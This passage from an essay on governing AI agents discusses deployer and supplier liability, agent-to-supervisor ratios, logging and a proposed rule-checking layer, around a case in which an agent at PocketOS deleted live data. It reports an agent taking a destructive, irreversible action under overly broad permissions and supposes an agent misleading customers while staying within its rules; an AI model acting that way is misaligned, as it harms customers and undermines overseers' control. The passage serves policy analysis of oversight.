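An advantage of making the deployer liable is that the government doesn't need to know the right ratio of agents to supervisors. The firm knows its own work best, and having to pay for damage gives it a reason to find out how many agents its staff can handle. This works only if the firm can pay. A company as small as PocketOS could go bankrupt over one bad deletion, and its customers would bear the rest of the loss.

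Suppliers can also sometimes prevent harm more easily than deployers can. Railway could delay deletions for all its customers with one change, while each customer would have to arrange a separate backup. It therefore makes sense for suppliers to bear some of the liability.

Whether a deployer should pay even when it took reasonable care is an open legal question. Blycha and colleagues warn that such strict liability would discourage firms from using agents unless they had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. They have an interest in saying so because they propose a system for managing that risk. Strict liability might also lead insurers to offer cover, and they would probably want to know how many agents each person supervises before quoting a price.

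Staffing duties deal with the engineer's problem most directly. Some laws already set ratios for human work, such as California's general limit of two patients per intensive-care nurse. A fixed ratio fits agents less well, because intensive-care patients need broadly similar attention, while one agent may send three requests a week and another three hundred. A more workable duty would require the firm to show that each overseer has enough time for the decisions that reach her, and would let her refuse more agents when she doesn't. This wouldn't have helped Crane, who was short of time only in the last nine seconds.

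Good logs let people find out what happened, but Shi and DiFranzo stress that they are only evidence, and that accountability also requires someone with the power to question and correct. They follow an action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. PocketOS did well on the trace, since Crane could publish the exact command. The permission was far too broad, there was no checkpoint, and nobody validated the deletion before it took effect. Recovery took days. Crane could contest the deletion by complaining publicly to Railway's chief executive, but the people waiting for their cars had no similar way to contest it.

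Logs can make the crumple zone worse. Blycha and colleagues see an advantage in recording each approval under a person's name, because this makes careless approval traceable. The engineer's record would show that she approved the deletion, but not that it was one of 800 requests that day. To be fair to her, the log should also include what the screen showed, how long the queue was, and who had assigned her 50 agents.

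Blycha and colleagues mainly propose building legal limits into agents. A register would link each agent to a legally responsible person or company. Before an agent acts, separate software would compare the action with machine-readable contracts and rules, then allow it, deny it, forward it or escalate it to a person. A rule against deleting live data would have stopped PocketOS's agent if Railway's system had also refused commands that hadn't passed the check.

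The proposal also addresses the ratio of agents to supervisors, because its rules can cap how many decisions reach one person. Suppose the engineer's cap is 200 a day. Each agent can then send her an average of four requests if there are 50 agents, but only two if there are 100. If their requests exceed the cap, the software narrows what the agents may do or requires a second approver. Adding agents would then reduce their freedom rather than take more of the engineer's attention. An agent also couldn't approve requests from agents it had created, so a growing group couldn't supervise itself.

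Nobody has yet shown that this works in practice, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical testing among the open questions. The rules also can't cover situations their writers didn't think of. An agent could stay under its spending limit and deal only with approved customers while misleading them about prices. The software can pass doubtful cases to a person, but Blycha and colleagues accept that it can't control how well that person judges them.
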